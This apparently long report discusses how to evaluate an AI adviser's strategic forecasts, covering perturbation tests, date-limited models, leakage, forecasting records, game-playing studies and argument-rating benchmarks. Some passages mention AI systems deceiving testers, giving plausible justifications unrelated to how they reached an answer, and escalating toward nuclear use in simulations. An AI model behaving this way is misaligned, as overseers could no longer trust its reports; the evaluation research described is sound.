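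When a prediction about an open system fails, we can't tell from that alone which assumption was wrong. Oreskes and her co-authors give the example of someone who says she will stay at home and revise a paper if it rains. It rains, but she goes out because of a death in the family. Her statement was correct about her plans but incomplete. A successful prediction is ambiguous too, because different models can predict the same result and two errors in one model can cancel out. For example, an AI adviser might overestimate how often rivals cheat on agreements and underestimate how much they gain by cheating. Its forecasts could be accurate until a new agreement with much better inspections reduced the cheating, and the first error no longer offset the second.

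The argument is compatible with relying on some models of open systems. The atmosphere is an open system, and people are right to trust tomorrow's weather forecast because forecasters have compared thousands of earlier forecasts with the actual weather. Oreskes and her co-authors accept that agreement with observations gives a model some support, which they call *confirmation*. The adviser on the six-month limit also has to predict an open system, but it has almost no observations that could confirm its model.

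### Whether a country can slow AI research and keep its lead

Two current disputes show what perturbation tests can establish when outcomes are missing. The first is whether the United States could slow its AI research without losing its lead over China. *Can the US slow AI R&D and keep its lead over China?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that it probably could. The slowdown it considers would apply only to research, for example through a cap on the computing power companies use for it, while they continue to sell and use the AI they have.

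Parrack's main argument is that America's advantage lies more in having about nine times as much computing power as China than in its models being a few months ahead. If China put half of its computing power into research and the United States matched that amount, the United States would have 17 times as much left for other uses. Parrack also argues that a lead is worth little if China can steal the models, and that a slower pace would give companies time to improve their security. OpenAI has already lost weeks or months to failed training runs and forced pauses, so he thinks a steadier pace might reduce overall speed only a little.

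Opponents of a slowdown start from the size of the US lead over China in AI. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* reports that David Sacks, President Trump's former adviser on AI, put the lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". Trump has argued that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

A tester could vary the American advantage in computing power, the length of the lead, the length of the slowdown and the quality of the companies' security. Both camps would probably agree that the chance of keeping the lead should rise with a larger computing advantage, a longer lead or better security, and fall with a longer slowdown. The length of the lead had no agreed direction in the question about the six-month limit, because a country with a longer lead had more to lose if the rival cheated. That problem doesn't arise here, because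 the country slows down on its own and there is no agreement to cheat on. Sacks objects to slowing down because the lead is short. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, favours slowing down but also treats the lead as the limit on how far to go.

The camps disagree about how much Chinese progress depends on American progress. A simple calculation with invented rules shows why this matters. Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead and works at half speed for a year, making six months of progress instead of 12.

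| How much of China's speed follows America's | Chinese progress in the year | American lead afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 months | 1 month |
| Half | 9 months | 4 months |
| All | 6 months | 7 months |

An adviser could assume any of the three rows and still satisfy all the shared relations. The tester could write one row into the question, but she would then be supplying the answer to the main dispute. Evidence about which row is right is limited. ChinaTalk describes the data behind the Institute for Progress's estimate as useful but scarce, and the data come from a period when copying was easier. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its recent countermeasures reduced the data harvested for distillation by 90% to 99%, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on computing power or automated research would shrink the United States'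 lead but probably not eliminate it.

Some of the apparent facts also vary by source. ChinaTalk puts the top American companies' advantage in computing power at 16 to one, while Parrack puts the country's advantage at nine to one and a single leading company's at about 3.5 to one. These figures measure different things, and a tester who put the wrong one in the question would still get an answer that passed the invariance and sensitivity tests.

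People also have not agreed on what would count as keeping the lead. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none of them had a clear answer. If the lead fell from seven months to four, one camp could call the slowdown a success and the other a failure.

### Whether AI-driven research will become self-sustaining

The second dispute concerns the research that the six-month limit would restrict. AI systems already help to build better AI systems, and the question is whether this loop will become strong enough to speed itself up. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, define *self-sustaining acceleration* as progress in AI that speeds up even without more human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. In their model, this happens when

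r × e × c > 1

Here r is the return to research, estimated by dividing the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little computing power it takes to train a model of a given ability. The term e is the proportional increase in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general score of AI ability, and c is the number of index points gained from a given proportional increase in algorithmic efficiency.

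Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1 and c at 6.5, so the loop keeps itself going only if e exceeds about 0.15, meaning that each extra index point makes research about 15% more productive. A tripling of algorithmic efficiency adds about seven points to the index. At roughly 15% per point, that triples research effort, which triples efficiency again. At 9% per point, research effort does not quite double, and each round is weaker than the last.

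The 9% gain per point is the paper's rough estimate for the period since early 2025. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, while the index rose 16 points, and 16 successive gains of 9% multiply to about four. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, but that the gain per point is probably increasing. They write that they have "almost no evidence" for e, the number the conclusion depends on.

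The paper's value for r is also uncertain. It assumes that algorithmic efficiency and research effort both triple every year, but the paper lists several other estimates for efficiency. With those estimates, and research effort still tripling, the same formula gives different thresholds.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return to research, r | Gain needed per index point |
|---|---|---|
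| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.00 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.10 | 7% |

With the highest estimate, 9% would be enough. That estimate covers the whole training process, while the other two cover only its first stage. Faster growth in research effort would also raise the threshold again. Still, a reasonable change to one input reverses the paper's tentative answer.

The calculation also has a weakness like the one Lucas described. Dividing one growth rate by the other gives the return to research only while algorithmic progress continues at a steady rate. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect the rate to stay steady if the loop takes off, which is when policymakers would most need the estimate.

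Others expect more, or expect it sooner. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a cofounder of Anthropic, gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system would be able to build its own successor without help. Tom Davidson of Forethought, the research group that published Parrack's article, argues that the recent evidence for faster AI progress also makes an explosive acceleration more likely. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues find empirical support for rapid progress towards automated research, but are less sure how much this will speed up AI capabilities. Clark's forecast and the 9% estimate can both be right, because each improvement could be harder to make than the last even if an AI system did all the research.

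A tester could examine an adviser's forecast on this question by varying how much each index point adds to research productivity, how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and how much computing power companies have for experiments. Most people in the dispute would accept that the probability of self-sustaining acceleration should rise with the first, fall with the second, and rise or stay the same with the third. No such test would settle how strongly better AI raises research productivity today, or whether shortages of computing power, data or human judgement will stop the increase before it reaches the threshold. In a note for METR (2026), which measures what AI systems can do, two of the paper's authors call their calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

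Watching events might not quickly settle whether AI self-improvement has become self-amplifying. According to the model in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), this can happen before anyone sees progress accelerate, and progress can be rapid even if it hasn't happened. The definition also requires holding chips and staff fixed, but companies keep adding both, so nobody observes what would happen if they didn't.

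A visible acceleration might also be short. Suppose training involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them 100 times cheaper. The total cost falls from 2 units to 1.01, so efficiency almost doubles, but further work on the cheaper process can save at most another 0.01 units. An adviser that had predicted self-sustaining acceleration would look right until the spurt ended.

### How serious the missing feedback is

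In *Increasing AI Strategic Competence as a Safety Approach*, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about AI risk, argues that high-level strategy, like philosophy, gets little or no feedback from reality and depends on human judgements of quality. He thinks strategy may still be much easier to improve than philosophy, because people have a clearer idea of what good strategy is and because it is continuous with smaller strategic tasks on which AI is easier to train.

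Ben Goldhaber is more optimistic about competence, writing in a reply to Dai that he expects it to "largely track general model capabilities". He thinks getting rival parties to trust the same advice is a separate problem that will need deliberate work on checking and auditing. The distinction matters to the official because an adviser could become good at strategy without her having any way to confirm it.

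The evidence on whether judgement keeps up with other abilities is mixed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* for February and March 2026, which Cooper and colleagues cite, found that AI agents had significantly worse judgement and reliability than human experts. It described them as exceptionally strong on problems where they can easily try many approaches and verify progress. AI systems would show this pattern if they improved fastest where training can reward correct answers. However, the finding concerns agents from early 2026, and the evidence for their strength on easily checked problems comes partly from publicly reported anecdotes.

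Judgement has also been improving. Cunningham and colleagues report an Anthropic comparison in which Claude Mythos Preview made better AI research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. Scores on Cooper and colleagues' Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen at a roughly constant rate since late 2024. But at three companies, the company's best model on many other benchmarks was not its best on the index, so general ability is an imperfect guide to a model's score on the index.

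Some participants in these debates reply that much strategic advice is hard to check only when it is given. After six months, some of the predictions in a strategy memo have come true or failed, and AI companies could use those results in training. This is a good answer for parts of the advice on the six-month limit, such as whether the rival will admit inspectors on time, and the results of these short-term predictions are partial evidence about the adviser. But experts may still disagree after two years about whether a plan for making advanced AI safe is any good, and waiting will not show what would have happened if the government had refused.

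*Which questions can't we punt?*, an essay on priorities in AI strategy, recommends postponing questions about the later stages of the transition where possible. Its guess is that the world will have 100 times as much capacity for strategic research in about five years (perhaps as few as 1.5 or as many as 15), largely because of AI. It also questions whether anyone can reach trustworthy conclusions about events beyond a "foresight horizon".

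The government cannot postpone its answer to the rival, but it can decide only what it must. If the agreement ends after six months unless both sides renew it, the official can wait to decide on a permanent limit until she knows whether the inspections worked. The first six months will still depend on an unchecked estimate of what automated research is worth to each side.

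## Evidence from questions whose outcomes are known

The official can still find out how accurately the adviser answers other questions whose outcomes are known or soon will be. Comparing an answer with an outcome can expose an error in the background assumption b, which cancelled out when the tester compared two answers. But every question the tester can score differs from the one the official asked, so a good record helps only to the extent that accuracy on those questions predicts accuracy on the official's.

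### Asking a model about events after its time

In a *historical test*, researchers ask a model trained only on text written up to a fixed date about a development that was unprecedented then. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 would make a good test case for the six-month limit. Five naval powers agreed to stop building battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions, and rivals had never before limited their main weapons on that scale. The treaty capped the size of cruisers but not their number, and the navies responded by building large cruisers. In 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

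A tester could describe the treaty to a model trained without information about the 1920s and ask whether the shipbuilding effort would stop or move to other ships. If advisers A and B applied their assumptions about AI research to shipbuilding, A would predict that most of the effort would stop and B would predict that it would move. The history would provide evidence against A, which no perturbation test could do.

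*Time Machine Experiments* (2026) warns that telling a modern model to pretend it is in an earlier year does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge is only causally related to the question. A model told that it is 1913 and asked to forecast the demand for nurses in 1916 could avoid mentioning the First World War and still give a figure that reflects it.

Researchers have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) describes models trained on Polish writing from before 1918 and lists several other families. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B has versions whose training text ends at dates between 1913 and 1946. Talkie, one of the largest models of this kind, was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930.

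Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, built TypewriterLM from 54 billion tokens, nearly all of them from digitised library books. To check that the model really stopped at 1913, they gave it descriptions of historical events from 1700 to 2025 and measured its surprise at each one:

surprise = −log₂(P) / n

The score is −log₂(P)/n, where P is the probability the model assigns to the exact words of the description and the year, and n is the length of that text in bytes. A 100-byte text with a probability of 2⁻⁸⁰ scores 0.8. For models trained on old text, descriptions of events after their cutoffs were less predictable and so scored higher, while the scores of Llama 3.1, a modern model, stayed comparatively flat.

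This result shows that the cutoff had an effect, but not that the model can forecast. TypewriterLM is also a weak reasoner by current standards. It answered 43% of a set of easy multiple-choice science questions correctly. Guessing would have scored about 25%, and a modern model about half its size scored 77%. If TypewriterLM failed the naval test, the official would learn little about her adviser, which is a far more capable system.

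A historical test may be more useful for comparing ways of reasoning. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, points out that it is hard to judge a forecasting method from history because its supporters seldom left a set of predictions. A model could supply them if the tester instructed one copy of a date-limited model to reason from the closest precedent and another to work out each side's incentives. The tester could then see which copy did better on 50 old cases. The official could ask her adviser to use the better method, although the method that suits a weak model may not suit a strong one.

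### Leakage

*Leakage* occurs when information from after the cutoff reaches the model. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives two main reasons to doubt claims that models forecast as well as people: leakage takes many forms, and good test results may not extend to real forecasting.

Later information leaks into old books when their owners add to them, so Luo and colleagues had to remove library stamps, catalogue numbers, donors' notes and web addresses from their scans. It also leaks in when a model is trained to answer questions, because developers usually take the example answers from modern people or models. Luo and colleagues allowed only answers made from the words of a passage published before 1913, plus a short list of words such as "the" and "this". They do not claim to have removed every leak, and they report that Talkie could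 name the American president of 1936, although its training text was supposed to end in 1930.

A tester would notice an error like that, but probably not that a model's pessimism about naval treaties came from a preface an editor added in 1950. *Time Machine GPT* (2024) gives a more recent example, in which a model associates "Enron" with "bankrupt". Such a model would look perceptive if asked about Enron's prospects as of 1999, even though it had made no forecast.

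The tester can leak information herself. A model trained only on text up to 1913 has no information about the First World War, so before asking about the treaty she would have to explain what had happened since. She knows that cruisers turned out to matter, and if she mentions them in her summary, she gives away part of the answer.

The simplest protection is to ask the official's own adviser only about events after its training ended. But that leaves only a few months of events, and few of those will be unprecedented.

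### Choosing the cases

Selecting cases unevenly can mislead as badly as leakage. Suppose history contains 20 agreements that limited a technology. In ten of them the restricted activity stopped, and in the other ten it moved elsewhere. Adviser A always predicts that it will stop and adviser B that it will move, so each is right half the time. Failures are more memorable, so a tester who writes down the first six agreements she remembers might list five in which the activity moved and one in which it stopped. B would then score 83% and A 17%.

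She can avoid this by fixing a selection rule, such as "every agreement between two or more states to limit a weapon, signed between 1900 and 1940", before she looks at any outcomes. The rule will bring in dull cases that her memory would have left out.

Deadlines cause a less obvious bias. If a tester in 2026 collects questions of the form "Will this happen by 2030?" and keeps the ones that already have an answer, nearly all the answers will be yes, because a no usually has to wait until 2030. A model that said yes to everything would look like an excellent forecaster. Keeping only questions whose deadlines have passed avoids this bias.

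### Predictions that come due soon

The tester can score the short-term predictions that the advice implies by asking the adviser for a probability, a deadline and a rule for deciding the answer to each, then calculating a Brier score once the outcomes are known. Unlike a historical test, this tests the adviser the official actually uses, and the outcomes cannot leak to it because they have not happened yet.

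The choice of predictions matters more than their number. Suppose A and B both give a 90% chance that the rival's foreign minister will attend the next round of talks. Whether or not the minister attends, the result cannot favour either adviser. Now suppose the rival closes one of its laboratories for a safety review. A gives a 20% chance that the laboratory's researchers will restart their work at another site within a month, and B gives 70%. If they do, the odds in favour of B rise by a factor of 0.70/0.20, or 3.5. If they don't, the odds in favour of A rise by a factor of 0.80/0.30, or about 2.7.

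In the earlier calculation, it took 26 independent passes of a perturbation test to quadruple the odds that a model was right. One well-chosen prediction raises the odds by almost as much, because the two advisers disagree about it for the same reason they disagree about the agreement. The connection is imperfect, since researchers might move after one laboratory closes but have nowhere to go when every laboratory in the country stops.

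### What the forecasting records show

AI systems have become good at ordinary forecasting. In October 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published results from ForecastBench, its ongoing comparison of models and people. Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier tournaments, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.081 (lower is better). The best model at the time, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101. The institute projected that models would catch up around November 2026, with an interval from December 2025 to January 2028. An official in October 2026 should therefore not assume that a good human forecaster would beat her AI adviser at predicting next month's events.

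Forecasts of AI progress have a worse record. In 2022 the institute asked superforecasters and specialists about AI and other sources of risk. Its 2025 review, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, found that both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists 8.6%, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. One did in July 2025.

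*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. Published in April 2025, it describes how AI might come to automate its own development within about two years. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), by the same authors, puts measurable progress at about 65% of the predicted pace and rates most of the qualitative predictions as on schedule. The authors deserve credit for publishing a grade, but because they graded their own work, they had some freedom in deciding what counted as on schedule.

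An adviser trained on the 2022 forecasts would have expected too little progress, and one trained on *AI 2027* would have expected too much, so the official can't use either record to decide whether to raise or lower the 62%. The early part of *AI 2027* also provides little evidence about its most disputed claim, that automated research will greatly speed up progress later on, because someone who expects steady growth and someone who expects an explosion can make almost the same predictions for the first year. Similarly, the institute's review found no clear relation between how accurate people had been on the short-term questions and how worried they were about long-term catastrophe.

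A record from a calm period may also fail to predict how well a model will do once conditions change. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that learned to predict economic indicators during a boom and might do badly in a downturn. The transition to advanced AI could be such a change.

### Forecasting an event and predicting the effect of an action

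A forecaster can be perfectly accurate about what will happen and still give bad advice. Suppose half of all pairs of rival states trust each other. Agreements last 90% of the time between trusting rivals and 30% of the time between distrustful ones, whether or not they include inspections. But trusting rivals are more willing to let inspectors in, so 80% of their agreements include inspections, compared with 20% for distrustful rivals.

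Among agreements with inspections, four in five are between trusting rivals. The share that lasts is therefore

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30% = 78%

Among agreements without inspections, the proportions are reversed and 42% last. A forecaster that gives 78% when it sees an inspection clause and 42% when it doesn't will be right about how often agreements last, and will have a better Brier score than one that ignores the clause.

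The official asks whether to insist on inspections in an agreement with a distrustful rival. Insisting would not help, because the inspection clause reflected existing trust and did not cause agreements to survive. Yet the forecaster's figures suggest that it would raise the chance of success by 36 percentage points. The adviser would also pass the sensitivity test, since its estimate falls when the tester removes the inspections.

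The tester could score any number of additional forecasting questions without exposing the mistake, as long as states kept choosing inspections for the same reasons. She needs cases where inspections did not depend on trust. If an international body had required inspections in some agreements and not in others, for reasons unrelated to the states involved, comparing the two groups would show the clause's true effect. Such cases are rare in arms control.

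### Games, where both options can happen

A tester can replay a computer game from the same position, accepting an agreement in 100 copies and refusing it in another 100. No other source of evidence shows what would have happened if the player had chosen differently. A game can also have rules that no book describes, so an adviser cannot succeed by reciting what it has read.

John Chen, who discussed Civilization V on the ChinaTalk podcast, has led three studies of how language models play the game. In all three, a model sets the overall strategy, such as what to research and how aggressive to be, while the game's built-in AI moves the armies and runs the cities. *Vox Deorum* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two freely available models with the built-in AI over 2,327 complete games against three opponents. The models' win rates were 2.7 and 1.6 percentage points lower than the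 built-in AI's, and neither difference was statistically significant.

The models reached this result while changing strategy less often than the built-in AI, which did so about 52 times per 100 turns, compared with 34 for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B and 14 for the Chinese model GLM-4.6. The researchers also saw occasional wishful thinking, such as a model switching to a strategy meant for finishing off a beaten enemy while it was losing the war.

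In the larger *CivBench* study, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) ran 307 eight-player games using seven models. Because a game lasts hundreds of turns and yields only one winner, they trained a separate program to estimate each player's chance of winning at every turn. They could not use the game's own score because it predicted conquests reasonably well but other kinds of victory badly. A tester who scored a policy simulation by the size of the country's lead might likewise be using a measure that predicts only some kinds of success.

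They rated the players on the Elo scale, which chess also uses, and set the built-in AI at 1500. Four combinations of model and set-up scored about the same as it, from 1491 to 1503, and none was consistently better. A control player that chose technologies and policies at random scored 1339. By the usual Elo formula, it would still finish ahead of the built-in AI about 28% of the time, so much of the performance comes from the part of the game that the models did not control.

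Most models changed their goal only when they were already losing, often with a chance of winning well below the 12.5% that each of eight equal players would have. On ChinaTalk, Chen added that the models rarely considered second-order effects. They could foresee that a country they invaded would fight back, but overlooked that a third country might attack both during the fighting. This is his reading of the games, not a figure from the studies, but it suggests that the official, when considering the six-month limit, could ask what a third country would do while the two rivals held back.

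These findings come from older models than an official would consult in October 2026, and newer models may plan better. Chen and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about real-world competence from the game and advise against using similar systems for real decisions at present.

In the third study, *To Nuke or Not to Nuke*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) took 130 moments at which a model had raised its willingness to use nuclear weapons, a setting from 0 to 100, and replayed them with 13 models under changed prompts. Adding a sentence about the harm that nuclear weapons do to civilians lowered the setting by an average of 9.5 points. Removing the previous player's written reasons lowered it by 7.1. Telling the models that this was not a game had no reliable effect, and no combination of changes stopped the escalation entirely. The study measured what the models chose but not whether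 the choice helped them win, so it is closer to a perturbation test than to outcome evidence. Still, the effect of removing the written reasons suggests that an adviser that can see its own earlier memo may stick to the memo's conclusion, so the official should ask important questions in a new conversation.

Civilization V is also more familiar than it looks. Players have written guides to it for years, and although each game produces new positions, the principles of good play are probably in the training text. A benchmark for the next game in the series, also named *CivBench* (2026), acknowledges the same problem with that game. *Age of LLM* (2026) uses a new game and tells the models little more than the rules. An early nuclear attack decided 78% of the matches played under consistent rules. *Age of LLM* attributes this largely to a rule that lets players launch in secret and at the same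 moment, rather than to a failure to understand deterrence.

That explanation applies to every simulated world. Adviser A will give the better advice in a game whose designer decides that restricted research stops, and adviser B will if the designer decides that the research moves elsewhere. The outcomes reflect the designer's assumptions. A game can show whether an adviser learns how an unfamiliar world works and revises its advice in time, but it cannot show how the official's world works.

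### Tests in other fields

Greenblatt considers handing over nearly all AI safety research and strategy to AI systems, a larger step than asking them for advice. He assumes that somebody has separately ruled out systems that deceive their testers. People would still need to know how well the remaining systems do work that nobody can check, and he proposes to find out partly by testing them in better-understood fields, such as string theory. If developers kept decades of string theory research out of the training data, they could start a system from the field's early confusion and compare its progress with what physicists found.

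For the six-month limit, the tester could estimate the value of lost research time from cases such as a fire that closes a drug company's main laboratory for six months while its competitors carry on. Later records would show how far the company fell behind and whether it caught up. Fires happen to companies whether or not they were about to fail, so these cases also come closer to an experiment than a comparison of companies that chose to pause. An adviser that consistently overestimated the damage in such cases would probably overestimate it for AI research too, unless AI research differs in a way that matters. It might, because AI systems can help researchers develop later systems, and drugs don't help a laboratory discover new drugs in this way.

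The adviser may have read about a famous fire, so private records make better tests. Greenblatt suggests a similar use for unpublished research. Two organisations that study risks from advanced AI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and the Center on Long-Term Risk, hold unpublished work that may resemble the hardest tasks people would want AI to do. A tester could check whether a system reproduces their findings or improves on them. However, a match would show only that the system agrees with those researchers, and in many cases no outcome has confirmed that they were right.

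He also suggests forecasting as a test, provided developers have not trained the system to forecast. A system that had to work out for itself how to weigh evidence and where to spend its effort would show some of the judgement that strategy requires. Training for the test would weaken this evidence, as it would for consistency checks.

### Charting accuracy as questions get harder to check

None of these tests covers the official's question. Greenblatt would like to graph how well a system behaves as its tasks become longer and harder to check, for different amounts of human oversight in training. Ideally, researchers could then extend the curve to tasks that nobody can check, though he does not expect the real measurements to be that clean.

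An invented example shows what the official would need to use such a graph. The tester gives the adviser 100 questions at each of three levels. Each question has two possible answers and a known outcome, so guessing would score 50%.

| Level | Kind of question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Close precedents exist | 90% |
| 2 | Only partial precedents exist | 82% |
| 3 | Only distant precedents exist | 71% |
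| 4 | The six-month limit? | Unknown |

The best straight line through the three results falls 9.5 points per level and reaches 62% at level 4. This figure estimates how often the adviser picks the right answer on questions at that level. The adviser's own 62%, which matches by coincidence, is its estimate of how likely the agreement is to help.

With 100 questions per level, chance alone gives the level 4 estimate a 95% interval of about 49% to 75%, so the data don't rule out an adviser that does no better than a coin flip.

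The larger problem is the question mark in the table, because the levels only rank the questions and don't show how far the six-month limit is beyond level 3. If it is two steps beyond rather than one, the line predicts 52.5% accuracy. At three steps the line falls below 50%, which makes no sense because an adviser with no useful knowledge would still be right half the time. So the official needs a measure of novelty that places her question on the same scale as the scored ones. The tester might use the time experts need to check an answer, or the number of important facts that differ from the nearest precedent. These measures could put the six-month limit in different places, and three results are too few to show which one predicts accuracy.

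The answers used for scoring also become less certain as the questions become less familiar. Suppose experts supply the answers at level 3 because the outcomes are hard to interpret, and they are wrong 20% of the time. An adviser that was always right would score 80%, and one that shared all the experts' mistakes would score 100%. The curve would then partly measure agreement with experts.

Even with a perfect scale, extrapolating past the last point assumes that accuracy does not suddenly drop there. Like the adviser that generalised from past treaties, this one may have relied at all three levels on a pattern that held in every past case. Its accuracy could decline smoothly from 90% to 82% to 71%, then collapse without warning on the first question where the pattern failed. Greenblatt's strategy depends on a similar assumption, that ordinary changes in circumstances, without deception or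 sabotage, are unlikely to make the tests highly misleading.

The tester can partly check this by drawing the line through the first two levels only, which predicts 74% at level 3, and comparing that with the actual 71%. The small difference is some reason to trust the line for one more step of the same size. A large difference would have been a good reason to abandon it. Greenblatt proposes a comparable check on training methods: researchers choose a method using weak oversight, then see how much worse it looks under a better and more expensive evaluation.

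He thinks such tests will help developers improve their systems but doubts that they will provide high assurance. He also thinks good strategic decisions are harder to test with historical examples than most research is. If that were the only remaining obstacle, he would have people keep making the strategic decisions themselves for the time being and accept the loss of speed.

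## Evidence from judging the reasoning

Even when nobody can score the adviser's 62%, people can examine the argument for it. The argument may contain a false statement of fact, a step that does not follow, or an assumption the official has good reason to reject. An adviser can make any of these mistakes and still pass its perturbation tests, which compare only its answers.

### Breaking the advice into claims

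The tester starts by asking the adviser what it assumed beyond the facts in the question. She should ask in several new conversations, because each answer will leave something out, and then ask a human expert and a second AI system what is missing. Next she splits the advice into short claims that could be true or false separately. "Inspections make the agreement safe", for example, contains at least three claims: inspectors would notice forbidden research in a large data centre, the rival has no undeclared large data centres, and the research cannot run on small ones.

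She then marks the claims that somebody can check now. Satellite images and electricity records are evidence about undeclared data centres, and engineers can test whether the research runs on small data centres. But nothing available today would show whether the rival's leaders will order secret work in the fourth month.

An adviser may list assumptions that did not produce its answer, because a language model can write a plausible justification for a recommendation it reached in some other way. The tester can check by adding a sentence to the question that contradicts one of these assumptions. If the adviser says its answer assumes that the rival has no undeclared data centres, but still answers 62% when the question states that the rival has three, its explanation is wrong.

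### Finding the claims that would reverse the recommendation

Suppose the adviser reached its 62% the same way as the first adviser in the section on consistency checks, by weighing what happens if the rival keeps to the limit against what happens if it cheats. The tester can lower each of the three probabilities while keeping the other two fixed, and see when the total drops below 50%.

| Claim | Adviser's figure | Advice becomes "refuse" below | Overall figure if the claim is certainly false |
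|---|---|---|---|
| The rival keeps to the limit | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| Accepting is better, if the rival keeps to it | 80% | 63% | 6% |
| Accepting is better, if the rival cheats | 20% | Never | 56% |

The official need not spend time on the figure for what happens if the rival cheats, because no change to that figure alone would reverse the advice. She should check the other two carefully, because if both are ten points too high, the overall figure is exactly 50%.

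The evidence about data centres bears on whether the rival will keep to the limit. It is harder to check whether accepting is better if the rival does keep to it, because that depends on what six months of automated research is worth to each side. The official can break this claim down further. The country's own AI companies can tell her how much of their research is now done by AI systems, but not how far the rival would have got without the limit.

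*ARGORA* (2026) describes software that automates part of this work. Several copies of a language model, each playing a different expert, write arguments for and against the possible answers. The software maps which arguments support or attack others and calculates how much each one changes the final decision. This map could save the tester time, but it will omit any objection that none of the copies generates.

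Checking the claims can still take a long time. In his essay for Redwood Research, Greenblatt thinks the main difficulty in testing AI systems on long conceptual projects is that people may need many months or even years to verify the work. With a short list of claims that could reverse the advice, the official can concentrate on checking those.

### Rating an objection

Nobody will be able to check some of the claims on that list, and for those the official has to weigh the objections. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) contains a scoring guide that suits the task. An objection's *centrality* is the proportion of the position that would collapse if the claims the objection attacks were false. Its *strength* is how far it refutes those claims. Multiplying the two gives the proportion of the position that the objection refutes.

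If the rival were certain to cheat, the 62% would fall to 20%, a drop of about 68%, so an objection to the claim that the rival will keep to the limit has a centrality of 0.68. Suppose someone points out that the rival could rent computers in a third country, and the official finds this convincing enough to halve the 70% to 35%. The objection then has a strength of 0.5, and 0.68 × 0.5 = 0.34, so the overall figure falls by 34%, from 62% to 41%, and the advice changes to "refuse".

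Under the same guide, an appeal to authority adds nothing to an objection's strength. The objection "Most arms control experts oppose the limit" would score zero unless it included the experts' reasons.

Cooper and colleagues rate arguments because they think people can agree more easily on the quality of an argument than on the answer to a contested question. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but both sides often accept that a particular argument is important. Similarly, a supporter and an opponent of the six-month limit could agree that rented computers are a serious objection to a proposal that does not mention them, but a weak objection to one that already covers research abroad.

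### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The same researchers use these ratings to test AI systems. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains 560 texts that each defend a position on subjects such as philosophy, decision theory and the risks of advanced AI, along with 1,461 arguments against them. Experts gave the arguments 2,140 ratings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, explains that a model rates the same arguments, and its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100.

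One text offers an argument meant to derive a moral conclusion from facts alone. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. One critic objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". The objection sounds plausible but is mistaken, because that premise only reports what somebody believes. The second premise introduces the moral claim. Three experts gave the objection overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05 out of 1. Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, gave it 0.9.

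LMCA makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index, and the ACCoRD consistency checks and DTBench make up 20% each. DTBench is a set of 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, about situations in which someone can reliably predict what a model will do or in which the model deals with near copies of itself. Such situations could matter for the six-month limit if both governments took advice from the same model, because each could then partly predict the advice the other was getting.

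DTBench also has 130 questions about attitudes, which do not count towards the index. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses similar questions, gives an example in which two exact copies of an agent play a game. Each does better by betraying the other, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. One copy chooses first, and the other cannot see the choice. Decision theorists disagree about whether to cooperate, so a tester cannot mark either answer wrong.

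On 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the index, at 73.6 (95% interval ±2.1). Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA, because the experts' ratings are noisy. With 100 on the other two parts, the highest achievable index score is therefore about 91 (0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100). The best models have almost reached the limit on decision theory, where Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of the questions correctly. Scores have risen steadily since late 2024 with no sign of flattening, and the researchers loosely expect LMCA scores to start approaching their ceiling around August 2027. They plan to update the index as companies release models, so a newer model may already have passed 73.6.

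### What a high score means

An LMCA score measures agreement with a few people. One of them, Emery Cooper, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments. If she consistently underrates a certain kind of argument, a model must also underrate it to get the best score.

The raters agreed fairly well. The 2025 paper describes a check in which four to six people separately rated up to 52 arguments each, then discussed their ratings for seven or eight hours. On a scale from 0 to 1, each person's first ratings differed from the group's final average by 0.08 to 0.13. The best model at the time, GPT-5, differed by 0.17. After the discussion, the people's differences fell to between 0.06 and 0.07, and only three large disagreements remained.

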